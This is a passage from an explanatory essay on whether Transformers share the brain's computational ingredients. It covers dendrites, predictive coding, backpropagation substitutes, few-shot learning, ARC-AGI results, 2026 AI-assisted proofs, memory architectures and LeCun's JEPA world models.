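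If closing the channels raises the resistance by half, an input that would have changed the voltage by 2 millivolts changes it by 3. *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* describes multiplication-like effects found in several other systems, including those for locating sounds and planning movements. Attention and LSTM gates also multiply one signal by another, unlike a plain layer with fixed weights.

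The standard model also replaces individual spikes with an average level of activity. The timing of spikes can carry information that the average loses, though a network can keep it by treating each millisecond as a separate input, as Beniaguev and colleagues did. The brain may not need such precise timing everywhere. Dendritic spikes in cortical neurons last for tens of milliseconds, much longer than the spikes neurons send one another. *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* argues that these longer spikes make computation less sensitive to small timing errors.

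Feedback is a larger difference in organisation. Connections in the cortex run backwards and sideways as well as forwards, while activity in a Transformer moves through the layers in one direction until the model outputs a token. In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes mentions a theory that image networks need 50 or more layers to do what the brain does in about five, partly because the brain uses its layers repeatedly. Running five layers ten times is equivalent to running 50 layers once if the 50 layers repeat the same five sets of weights. Feedback saves parameters and allows more time for hard cases, but each round can use the same arithmetic.

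### Inference with generative models

Unlike these findings, Byrnes's 2020 proposal describes an algorithm for thinking. On this account, the cortex holds a huge collection of small generative models, most of which predict the activity of other models instead of raw sensations. An active "bird" model might predict, with low confidence, that the "is flying" model is active too. The "purple jar" model does little more than predict "purple" and "jar" together. When two incompatible models are active, such as "stationary" and "dancing", they compete until only one stays active.

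The competition resembles message passing, a method that repeatedly adjusts the confidence in each hypothesis in a network based on messages from neighbouring hypotheses. A first forward sweep activates the most promising models. These then exchange messages that activate some models and deactivate others until a consistent set remains. The brain must combine models because the world contains too many things for each to have its own. With 1,000 models each for texture, shape and behaviour, a brain could describe a billion kinds of object using only 3,000 models.

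Byrnes claimed four advantages for this design. First, searching for longer can give better results. Second, predicting forwards is easier to learn than working backwards. A student can learn what happens when they differentiate both sides of an equation, but no simple rule gives the first step of every proof. Third, new concepts require few examples. Someone who reads about quantum capacitance can build the idea from physics they already know, and their other beliefs about physics rule out most wrong versions. Fourth, the same machinery supports planning and imagining alternatives. To fit a book into a full bag, a person tries different ways of turning the book and shifting the contents until a combination works.

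One reader disputed the second advantage, since children can tell cats from dogs long before they can draw either. Byrnes replied that recognising a cat should be compared with imagining one, not drawing one, and that people may recognise animals by generating predictions. But Byrnes conceded that the case was less obvious for images than for proofs and inventions.

A related theory, predictive coding, gives part of this process an exact form. A higher area holds an estimate r of what is causing the input x. It predicts the input as Wr, and the error changes the estimate:

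new r = r + η Wᵀ(x − Wr)

Here η is a step size. With a single cause, W = 2, x = 6, η = 0.1 and an initial estimate of 1, the prediction is 2 and the error is 4. The estimate therefore rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 1.8. The error then falls to 2.4, and further rounds bring the estimate close to 3, which predicts the input perfectly. Each round takes two matrix multiplications, so this kind of inference needs no new operation. Choosing among billions of separate combinations is harder, because small adjustments can get stuck on a poor one.

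Byrnes hypothesized that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process. A trained layer could carry out one step of message passing, with attention connecting the relevant hypotheses and the shortcut connections letting each layer make a small correction. Outside the range of the training data, a system built for this kind of inference would keep doing it, but there would be no particular reason to expect a Transformer to continue correctly, since it can compute many other things.

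If one layer can carry out one step, the basic operation is sufficient, and Byrnes's objection applies to the architecture and training. The prediction about unfamiliar cases is also hard to test, because failures could have other causes. Gray's small Transformers inferred a rule entry missing from their training data, but that rule was far simpler than a new scientific concept.

### The case that brains and networks share their ingredients

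Another commenter on Byrnes's post took nearly the opposite view, writing that brain circuits don't obviously have many important components beyond matrix multiplication, ReLUs, "multiplicative gating interactions, and efficient sparsity". Sparsity means that only a small fraction of neurons are active at a time, which saves energy. The commenter was unsure how much the brain's other oddities matter, such as synapses that may change by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The evidence from dendrites and fly neurons fits this list of components fairly well, at least for computation.

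Some supporters of scaling also argue from evolution that human intelligence came from enlarging a common mammalian brain design until it could support language. A mouse brain has the same main components as a human brain, only smaller, and the cortex uses similar circuits for vision and for mathematics. On this view, culture then made humans more than clever animals by letting each person learn from the knowledge of many generations, much as the internet gives a language model more text than any one person could write.

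Size was probably not the only biological change. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that artificial networks of a given size imitate human neurons from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than they imitate the corresponding rat neurons. In simulations, the human cells could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes (local electrical events that depend on NMDA receptors) at once, compared with 14 for the rat cells. But some recordings found fewer NMDA spikes in human cells than in rodent cells, so the comparison is unsettled. Glia, the cells that support neurons, may matter too. Han and colleagues (2013) reported that mice with grafts of human glia did better on several learning tasks.

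Even if size explains most of the difference in intelligence between mice and people, evolution was enlarging a design that already worked in mammals. That would show that scaling can achieve a lot once a suitable architecture exists. Applying this to Transformers assumes that their architecture is already as suitable as a mouse brain's, which is the point in dispute.

### Hopfield networks and the hippocampus

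A more specific link between Transformers and brains comes from models of memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns and retrieves a whole pattern from a damaged piece. In a modern version, which Ramsauer and colleagues connected to Transformers in 2020, one step of retrieval is

new q = Σᵢ softmax(β q·kᵢ) kᵢ

where q is the damaged pattern, each kᵢ is a stored one, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose the network stores (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), and the cue is (1, 1, −1, 0), with the last entry missing. The scores are 3 and −1. With β = 1, the first pattern gets 98% of the weight, and the result is about (1, 0.96, −0.96, −0.96), which restores the missing entry.

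This is the attention formula with the stored patterns as both keys and values, and β equal to 1/√d. Byrnes thought the connection seemed relevant to the idea that Transformers imitate the brain's inference, but had not worked through it. The connection does mean that attention can already retrieve a memory from a fragment. However, a brain keeps its patterns in synapses for years, while attention normally compares activations that disappear once the model finishes with the text.

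In 2021, Whittington and colleagues showed that a Transformer that updates its position signals recurrently is closely related to a model of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories and navigating. Their network developed units that resemble the hippocampal region's place and grid cells, which track an animal's location.

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) proposes which cells might carry out attention. Pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex would compare keys arriving at their upper dendrites with queries arriving at their lower ones, and deeper cells would multiply the result by values. Experiments show that the surface cells control how strongly the deeper ones respond, but many circuits other than attention would need such control, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

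### Predicting brain activity from networks

Researchers also compare networks with brains by giving both the same input and predicting neural activity from the network's activations. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used networks trained to transcribe human speech to predict spikes recorded in squirrel monkeys. At most recording sites, the networks' middle layers predicted spikes better than a standard model based on sound frequencies. At some sites, they captured essentially all the predictable variation. Squirrel monkeys don't transcribe speech, so the match presumably reflects features useful for hearing in general.

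Language models give similar results for people. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of people reading sentences, and that models that predicted the next word better tended to match the brain better. But in 2024, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found that much of the match in such data had simpler causes. Brain measurements taken close together in time resemble one another, so when researchers split them randomly into training and test data, a predictor that uses only closeness in time can outperform a language model. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for the apparent success of an untrained model.

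Even a match that survives these checks would be limited evidence about algorithms. Two programs that sort a list in different ways can both keep track of the largest item so far, so the memory of one could be used to predict part of the other's. Similar activations suggest that brains and networks extract similar information from sentences, but they don't show how either one does it or whether the brain also does something the network cannot.

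### Backpropagation and its local substitutes

Brains and artificial networks seem to differ most in how they learn. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how it affects the final error, and backpropagation calculates these effects by working backwards from the output. Suppose the error has a slope of −2 with respect to the output, meaning that a slight increase in the output reduces the error by twice as much. A hidden unit that is active and feeds the output through a weight of 3 then has a slope of 3 × −2 = −6. If one of that unit's inputs is 0.5, the weight on that input has a slope of 0.5 × −6 = −3. The same procedure continues through every earlier layer. Passing the slopes back through a whole layer involves multiplying them by the transpose of its weight matrix, which is the matrix with rows and columns exchanged.

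Neurons probably can't carry out backpropagation exactly. Signals normally cross a synapse in one direction, so the error would need a separate return path whose weights matched the forward ones. Each neuron would also have to store its earlier activity until the error arrived. Finally, errors can be negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

The simplest alternative is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. It uses only local information, but it has no way of knowing whether the change will reduce an error. Researchers have therefore looked for local rules that approximate backpropagation:

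- **Feedback alignment** sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the random weight in the example above were 0.5 instead of 3, the hidden unit would receive −1 instead of −6, which is the wrong size but the right direction. Other units would at first be pushed the wrong way. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the forward weights tend to adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.
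- **Predictive coding** changes each weight in proportion to the local prediction error times the activity of the neuron making the prediction. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, this closely approximates backpropagation.
- **Dendritic error signals** would arrive at a pyramidal neuron's upper dendrites, while ordinary input arrives at the lower ones, so one cell could handle both.

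Neurons have the anatomy to carry error signals in their dendrites, but the role of these signals in learning is less certain. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) treats the neuron's separate compartments as established, but considers it only plausible that the upper dendrites receive prediction errors. Nobody has recorded the voltage in these dendrites in a living animal and shown that it encodes the specific quantities a task requires. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a cortical model that learns this way, but the model relies on negative firing rates, a strict hierarchy of areas and neurons that respond instantly.

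Local rules have also been hard to scale. Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that several did much worse than backpropagation on large image-recognition tasks. The brain may use a better rule that nobody has found, or several rules. For instance, learning to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air depends on the cerebellum, while learning to fear a tone depends on the amygdala.

This uncertainty affects the question about training methods more than the one about matrix multiplication. The three proposed substitutes all use weighted sums and products, so existing chips could run any of them. If the cortex used predictive coding to reach much the same weights as backpropagation, the difference would be in implementation. But if it used a rule that learned lasting concepts from far fewer examples, today's training methods would lack something important, even if that rule used only familiar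 arithmetic.

Showing that networks lack a basic operation the brain uses would take stronger evidence. Suppose people could reliably find the one consistent interpretation of a scene with 10, 20 or 30 interacting parts in about the same time, while the smallest network that could do so, however it was designed or trained, grew tenfold with each added part. Recordings would also have to trace the human ability to a physical process in the cortex that networks can't imitate efficiently. Neuroscientists have not found such a process, but they also don't yet know what algorithm the cortex runs.

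## Learning new things from little data and keeping them

People can often learn a new idea from a page or two of explanation and still use it years later. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes doubted that a Transformer could do this, and this objection has held up better than the others he raised there.

Byrnes's example is quantum capacitance. A capacitor stores charge on two plates, and its capacitance is the charge it holds per volt. Some very thin plates, such as sheets of graphene, have few energy levels free for extra electrons. Each added electron has to take a higher level, which costs extra voltage. The effect acts like a second capacitor connected in series with the first:

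1/C_total = 1/C_plates + 1/C_quantum

If the plates alone would give 2 units and the quantum term is 6 units, the total is 1.5 units. A student who already understands ordinary capacitors can learn this quickly.

Byrnes was confident that a model could learn the concept from a large amount of text that used it, but "pretty skeptical" that it could use the concept properly after seeing one good explanation in its training data. Byrnes was more sceptical still that a model could invent the concept. Byrnes had little doubt that a model could adjust its activations quickly when it read something new, but thought this would take it only "a couple steps of inferential distance" beyond the concepts people commonly use. To go further, it would have to store each new idea in its weights and build on it.

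This amounts to claiming that storing a concept in the weights takes too many examples and that storing it in activations is a poor substitute. Either claim could be wrong independently of the other.

### One concept, stored in two places

Suppose developers trained a model before anyone had written about quantum capacitance. A user pastes in the explanation above and asks for the total when the two terms are 3 and 6. The model can answer through in-context learning, which works roughly like this:

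1. The model computes keys and values for every token of the explanation, in every layer.
2. When it reaches the question, the queries for "quantum capacitance" match keys from the explanation, and attention brings in the content, including the formula.
3. Later layers combine that content with what the weights already hold about fractions, and the model writes 2.

No weight has changed. If the user starts a new conversation without the explanation, the model knows no more about the subject than before.

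Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. A developer could write questions and answers about quantum capacitance and let gradient descent adjust the weights until the model predicts the answers. The concept would then be available in every conversation, but fine-tuning has two well-known problems.

First, the model may learn the wording of a text without learning to use its content. In 2024, Yang and colleagues at Stanford trained Llama 3 8B on a collection of books and articles totalling 1.3 million tokens, but this did not help it answer questions about the texts from memory. They then had a stronger model write 455 million tokens about how the people and ideas in the texts relate to one another. Training on those raised accuracy from about 39% to 56%. This took 350 tokens of restatement for each original token, which supports Byrnes's doubt about learning from a single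 explanation. But the remedy used an ordinary Transformer and ordinary training, and a model wrote the extra examples.

The second problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network had already learned. An example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 for any question about capacitance, and x₂ is 1 if the plates are ordinary metal. Both weights start at 1.

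| Training | Weights | Ordinary capacitor (should be 2) | Quantum case (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new concept | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On the quantum case alone | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| On both cases, mixed | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the quantum case alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is zero. This corrects the new answer but makes the old one wrong, because both questions use the first weight. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this effect in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number, then lost that ability while learning to add two.

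The last row of the table shows that the network had room for both answers. The standard remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with new ones. It works well when a developer still has the old data and enough compute to train on it again. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but this also limits what the network learns from new examples. In the example, a penalty as strong as the new error would stop the first weight at 2, and both answers would be off by one. Neither method resembles the way a person quickly learns a single fact.

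### How much data people and machines need

Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, about 10,000 times as many.

Driving gives a similar ratio. California requires teenage learners to practise for 50 hours with an adult, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. By January 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, or about 13,000 times as far, as well as more than 10 billion miles in simulation. The company opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix that October.

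Both ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. Chinchilla learned a good deal about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old has done. Waymo drove many of its miles to test its cars rather than train them, and it aimed for a better safety record than a new teenage driver has.

Childhood should count as training data. A 16-year-old has spent about 90,000 waking hours watching objects move and judging distances, so 50 hours of driving practice is more like fine-tuning than learning from scratch. LeCun has similarly argued that a young child takes in more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. This visual experience explains much of the gap between people and networks in how much training they need to drive. It explains less of the gap in language, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently.

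People cannot have inherited the brain's equivalent of trained weights, because the genome is too small to store them. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or at most 750 megabytes. The cortex has 16 billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, so storing even one bit per synapse would take thousands of times more space. People could have inherited an architecture, a learning rule, and some useful biases about objects, faces and speech. Counting evolution as training data therefore explains why people learn so fast, but it does little to support scaling an unchanged network, since sceptics think the network needs a better architecture and learning rule.

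Some of the gap closes without a new architecture. In 2025, Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a language model could do with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. They repeated the text many times, used much stronger penalties on large weights to discourage memorisation, enlarged the models and averaged the predictions of several. They estimated that this combination needed 5.17 times less data than a standard recipe to reach the same loss, which is a little under a fifth of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. Most developers had no reason to look for such savings while new text was cheaper than computation.

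### Why the first ARC-AGI test held out

Word counts don't separate learning ability from knowledge. In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a test meant to separate the two. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that loose objects fall, or that only the largest shape stays. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

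Larger pretraining barely helped. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) attributes this to base models being able only to retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, whereas every puzzle has its own rule. That is too strong a claim about Transformers in general, since Gray's small models inferred a rule entry that interpolation would have got wrong. But it describes the difficulty well, because in a single pass a model has to go straight from the examples to the answer. It can't propose a rule, find that the second example contradicts it, and try another.

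Progress had stalled until 2024, when two methods raised scores by doing extra computation while solving each puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 wrote out their attempts before answering. Contestants used test-time training, which briefly fine-tunes the model on the puzzle it is solving, and reached 53.5% on the private test set. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

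The second version, from March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25%.

The puzzles were less new to the models than these scores suggest. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

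A very small network can also do well on the first version. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a Transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and generating the answers took a little over four hours in total on one chip. Its designers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained on altered copies of the examples. This is striking data efficiency for a modified Transformer, but the same model solved only about 17% of the second version. It had learned one family of puzzles with little data and computation, which does not show that it could learn other kinds of tasks.

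### Games without instructions

The third version, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers allowed only ideas that people acquire early, such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones.

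The score depends on how many actions a player uses. On each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap for players who beat the human figure. In a game with five levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, up to a total of 15. Suppose a model completes level 1 at human speed and level 2 with twice as many actions, then gets stuck. It scores (1×1 + 2×0.25)/15, or 10%.

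Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranked those who completed it by their number of actions and used a performer near the middle as the human figure. It kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. Humans can solve 100% of the games in that sense, but a typical person might not solve them all.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of each five-level game, using three times as many actions as the human, would have scored 0.74%, so the models were mostly failing at levels meant as tutorials. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the errors in 160 runs by two slightly newer models. They often noticed what a single action did but could not combine such observations into an understanding of how the game worked. They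 also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong rules. This is close to what Byrnes had predicted.

It did not last. The scores below come from two set-ups. The foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the conversation gets long.

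| Model and date of report | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. ARC Prize also found that, on the standard set-up, the highest reasoning effort cost less than medium effort (about $26,000 compared with $48,000) because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

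The gap between the two columns comes entirely from what the model can remember within a game. OpenAI had already noticed this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official set-up of the time, which discarded its reasoning after every action. With reasoning kept and old context summarised, it reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so those two scores may not cover the same games. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

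It is less clear how much of the improvement is general. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Developers have also known the format since the spring and could have trained on similar games. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody has published the same comparison for the models that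 now score above 80%.

Even with that discount, models now learn the rules of unfamiliar games within a session, in fewer moves than most people. But the test does not cover what happens after the session. Its scoring does not reward a model for using what it learned in earlier games to play later ones better, and its designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes.

### Did the 2026 proofs contain new ideas?

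Byrnes's strongest doubt was about invention, and mathematics is a much harder test of invention than puzzles are. In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of open problems, including some that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

The first famous problem was solved in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had posed the question in 1946. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* argues that the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several subfields but pioneered no new technique. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The two accounts barely differ on what the model did, but they disagree on whether to call it new.

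OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture can be examined more closely because a specialist has traced its parts. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and become far more concentrated than it was at the start. The conjecture concerns how much milder this effect is when averaged over a period of time rather than measured at a single moment. Mathematicians had settled it in two dimensions and had partial results in higher ones. The general result implies the Bochner–Riesz, restriction and Kakeya conjectures, which are central problems in the same field.

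Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, identifies three main parts of the central argument:

1. From the wave, build a table of quantities that obeys a conservation law, much as the total amount of water stays fixed while it flows around. The construction uses extra variables besides space and time.
2. Use one entry of this table, which measures the square of the filtered wave, to set up an equation over the quaternions, numbers with four components that extend the complex numbers. The solution defines an energy.
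3. Show that this energy cannot grow much between the starting time and the later one.

Most parts of the proof have precedents. Kurt Friedrichs had studied the kind of flow behind the first step, and Gerald Kaiser and Raymond Streater had analysed waves by shifting them in imaginary directions of space and time, as the proof does. The overall mechanism resembles a theorem by Denis Serre, which also combines a conservation law with an equation of the same family. In Serre's theorem, a density appears to the power n/(n − 1), where n is the dimension. The density in OpenAI's proof is the square of a wave, so the wave itself appears to the power 2n/(n − 1). This is the critical exponent in the conjecture, which equals 4 in two dimensions and 3 in three.

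But the proof does more than apply Serre's theorem to waves. Its conservation law involves more variables than its equation does, so Serre's single inequality becomes a statement about how the energy varies, and the proof has to add a correction to cancel a term that could have either sign. Wang calls the approach the "coherent energy" method and suggests that one reason it works may be that it tracks how waves interfere with one another, whereas the usual method uses a chain of inequalities and may lose some of that information at each step.

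The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is harder to judge. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. They released 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and no readable account. Their argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but a person supplied at least one of the central ideas, so the proof doesn't clearly show what a model can invent on its own.

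Mathematicians who have looked at the proof are cautious about how new its ideas are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thinks the new proof has "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, says that "we just don't know what the proof is". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that Terence Tao said in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between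 two areas (which would be a recombination).

Byrnes himself says that people also get most of their new concepts by "snapping together a few pieces" of what they already know. By that standard, the coherent energy method, which came from a model, is a new concept. It is still unclear whether models can create something like the first notion of a negative number, which gives mathematicians new objects to think about. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at this "invention gap".

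The proofs do contradict the limit of a couple of inferential steps. The machine-written draft of the Riemann proof was more than a quarter of a million pages long. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, which means that much of the original length was unnecessary. Even the short version is a very long chain of dependent steps.

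### Ways to keep what was learned

A model could hardly build so much on its own results if each had to enter its weights first. It couldn't have held them all in its activations either. A context of a million tokens, the size that Kimi K3 can read, would hold only about four tokens per page of that draft. Most of the work must have been in files that the model, or Alpöge, consulted in parts.

**External notes** of this kind need no change to the network. They suit mathematics especially well, because once Lean has checked a lemma, a model can cite it by name in later steps without repeating its proof. Notes also helped on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's first prize for papers by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such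 as riding a bicycle.

**Very long contexts** keep everything in the activations, where the model can use it most flexibly. If a child hears 100 million words in 13 years, a million-token context holds about five weeks of what the child hears. Developers can extend an ordinary Transformer's context by further training, but full attention uses so much compute and memory that they have moved towards hybrid architectures.

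**Test-time training** temporarily adjusts the model's weights to fit the new material. If an ARC puzzle has three example pairs, the program can train the model to predict each one from the other two. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours gives many more. The model then answers the real question with its adjusted weights. This method raised competition scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI without any change to the architecture. Programs normally discard the adjusted weights before the next puzzle, so the model doesn't lose what it knew before, but it also keeps nothing it learned from the puzzle.

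**Learned memory modules** do change the architecture. Part of the network becomes a small memory that goes on learning while the model reads. In Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, the memory is itself a small neural network M. For each token it measures the error

‖M(k) − v‖²

where k is the token's key and v its value, and then takes a step of gradient descent to reduce that error. A surprising token causes a large error and so a large change, while a decay term gradually clears out old content. The researchers reported that Titans could find details in texts of more than 2 million tokens. The idea is less exotic than it sounds. Kimi Delta Attention corrects its memory matrix by (v − v̄)kᵀ, which is also a gradient step on a squared error, so about three quarters of K3's layers already learn in this way as they read. Like other activations, though, that memory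 starts afresh with each new text.

**Nested learning**, introduced in 2025 by some of the same Google researchers, aims to provide something between a memory that lasts minutes and weights that never change. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some blocks update after every few tokens, others after thousands, and the slowest hardly at all, so a new idea could pass from faster blocks to slower ones without overwriting everything at once. The test model, Hope, did somewhat better than Titans and a standard Transformer on language tests at 1.3 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of K3's size. Average scores on language tests also give little evidence of whether a model remembers what it learned a year earlier.

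| Method | Where the new idea is stored | Changes the architecture? | Changes the training? | Lasts beyond the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External notes | Text files | No | Optional | Yes |
| Very long contexts | Activations | Often, to save computation | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning with replay | Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test-time training | Weights, temporarily | No | Yes | Usually not |
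| Learned memory modules | A memory that updates while reading | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Nested learning | Weights that update at several speeds | Yes | Yes | Intended to |

All six use matrix multiplication and nearly all use gradient descent, so none of them supports the view that AGI needs a different basic operation. If notes and replay are enough, the solution is the kind of tweak that position 3 on Byrnes's list allows. If lasting learning needs something like nested learning at full scale, position 4 is closer to the truth.

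The results so far do not decide between these possibilities. The ARC scores cover only minutes of learning, and the proofs come from a field where a program can check every stored result. A more direct test would be to teach one model a long series of new subjects over several months, each depending on the last, then take away the textbooks and examine it on all of them. A series as long as Byrnes's 500 insights would show whether notes are enough or the model has to store the ideas in its weights.

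## The proposed alternatives and what they are built from

Researchers who doubt that today's language models can reach AGI have proposed several replacements and additions. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares such ideas by how much ancestry they would share with current models. Its family tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the Transformer (2017) to chain of thought (2024), and a new design could branch off at any point. The essay predicts that AGI will use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well.

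### LeCun: predict descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. He still expects language models to become more useful for writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

A program that generates video could serve as a world model, but it would have to predict every pixel, including details nobody could foresee, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), from 2022, predicts a compressed description of the scene. An encoder E turns each observation o into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor P takes an embedding and an action a, and estimates the embedding of the next observation. In slightly simplified notation,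 the version in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) trains both parts to minimise

‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term alone has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the embedding (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) with no error. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this failure representation collapse. The second term, R, penalises collapse, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

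The best-known robot results come from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project that included LeCun. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the embeddings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they computed the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The robot chooses its movements like this:

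1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions at random and predict the embedding that each would lead to.
3. Keep the candidates that come closest to the goal's embedding, draw new ones around them, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Carry out the first action, take a new picture and start again.

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Each percentage is based on only 20 trials.

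V-JEPA 2 also planned each action in 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for Cosmos, a model that generates video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a speed advantage of about 15 times. But V-JEPA 2 examined ten times as many candidates per action, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate.

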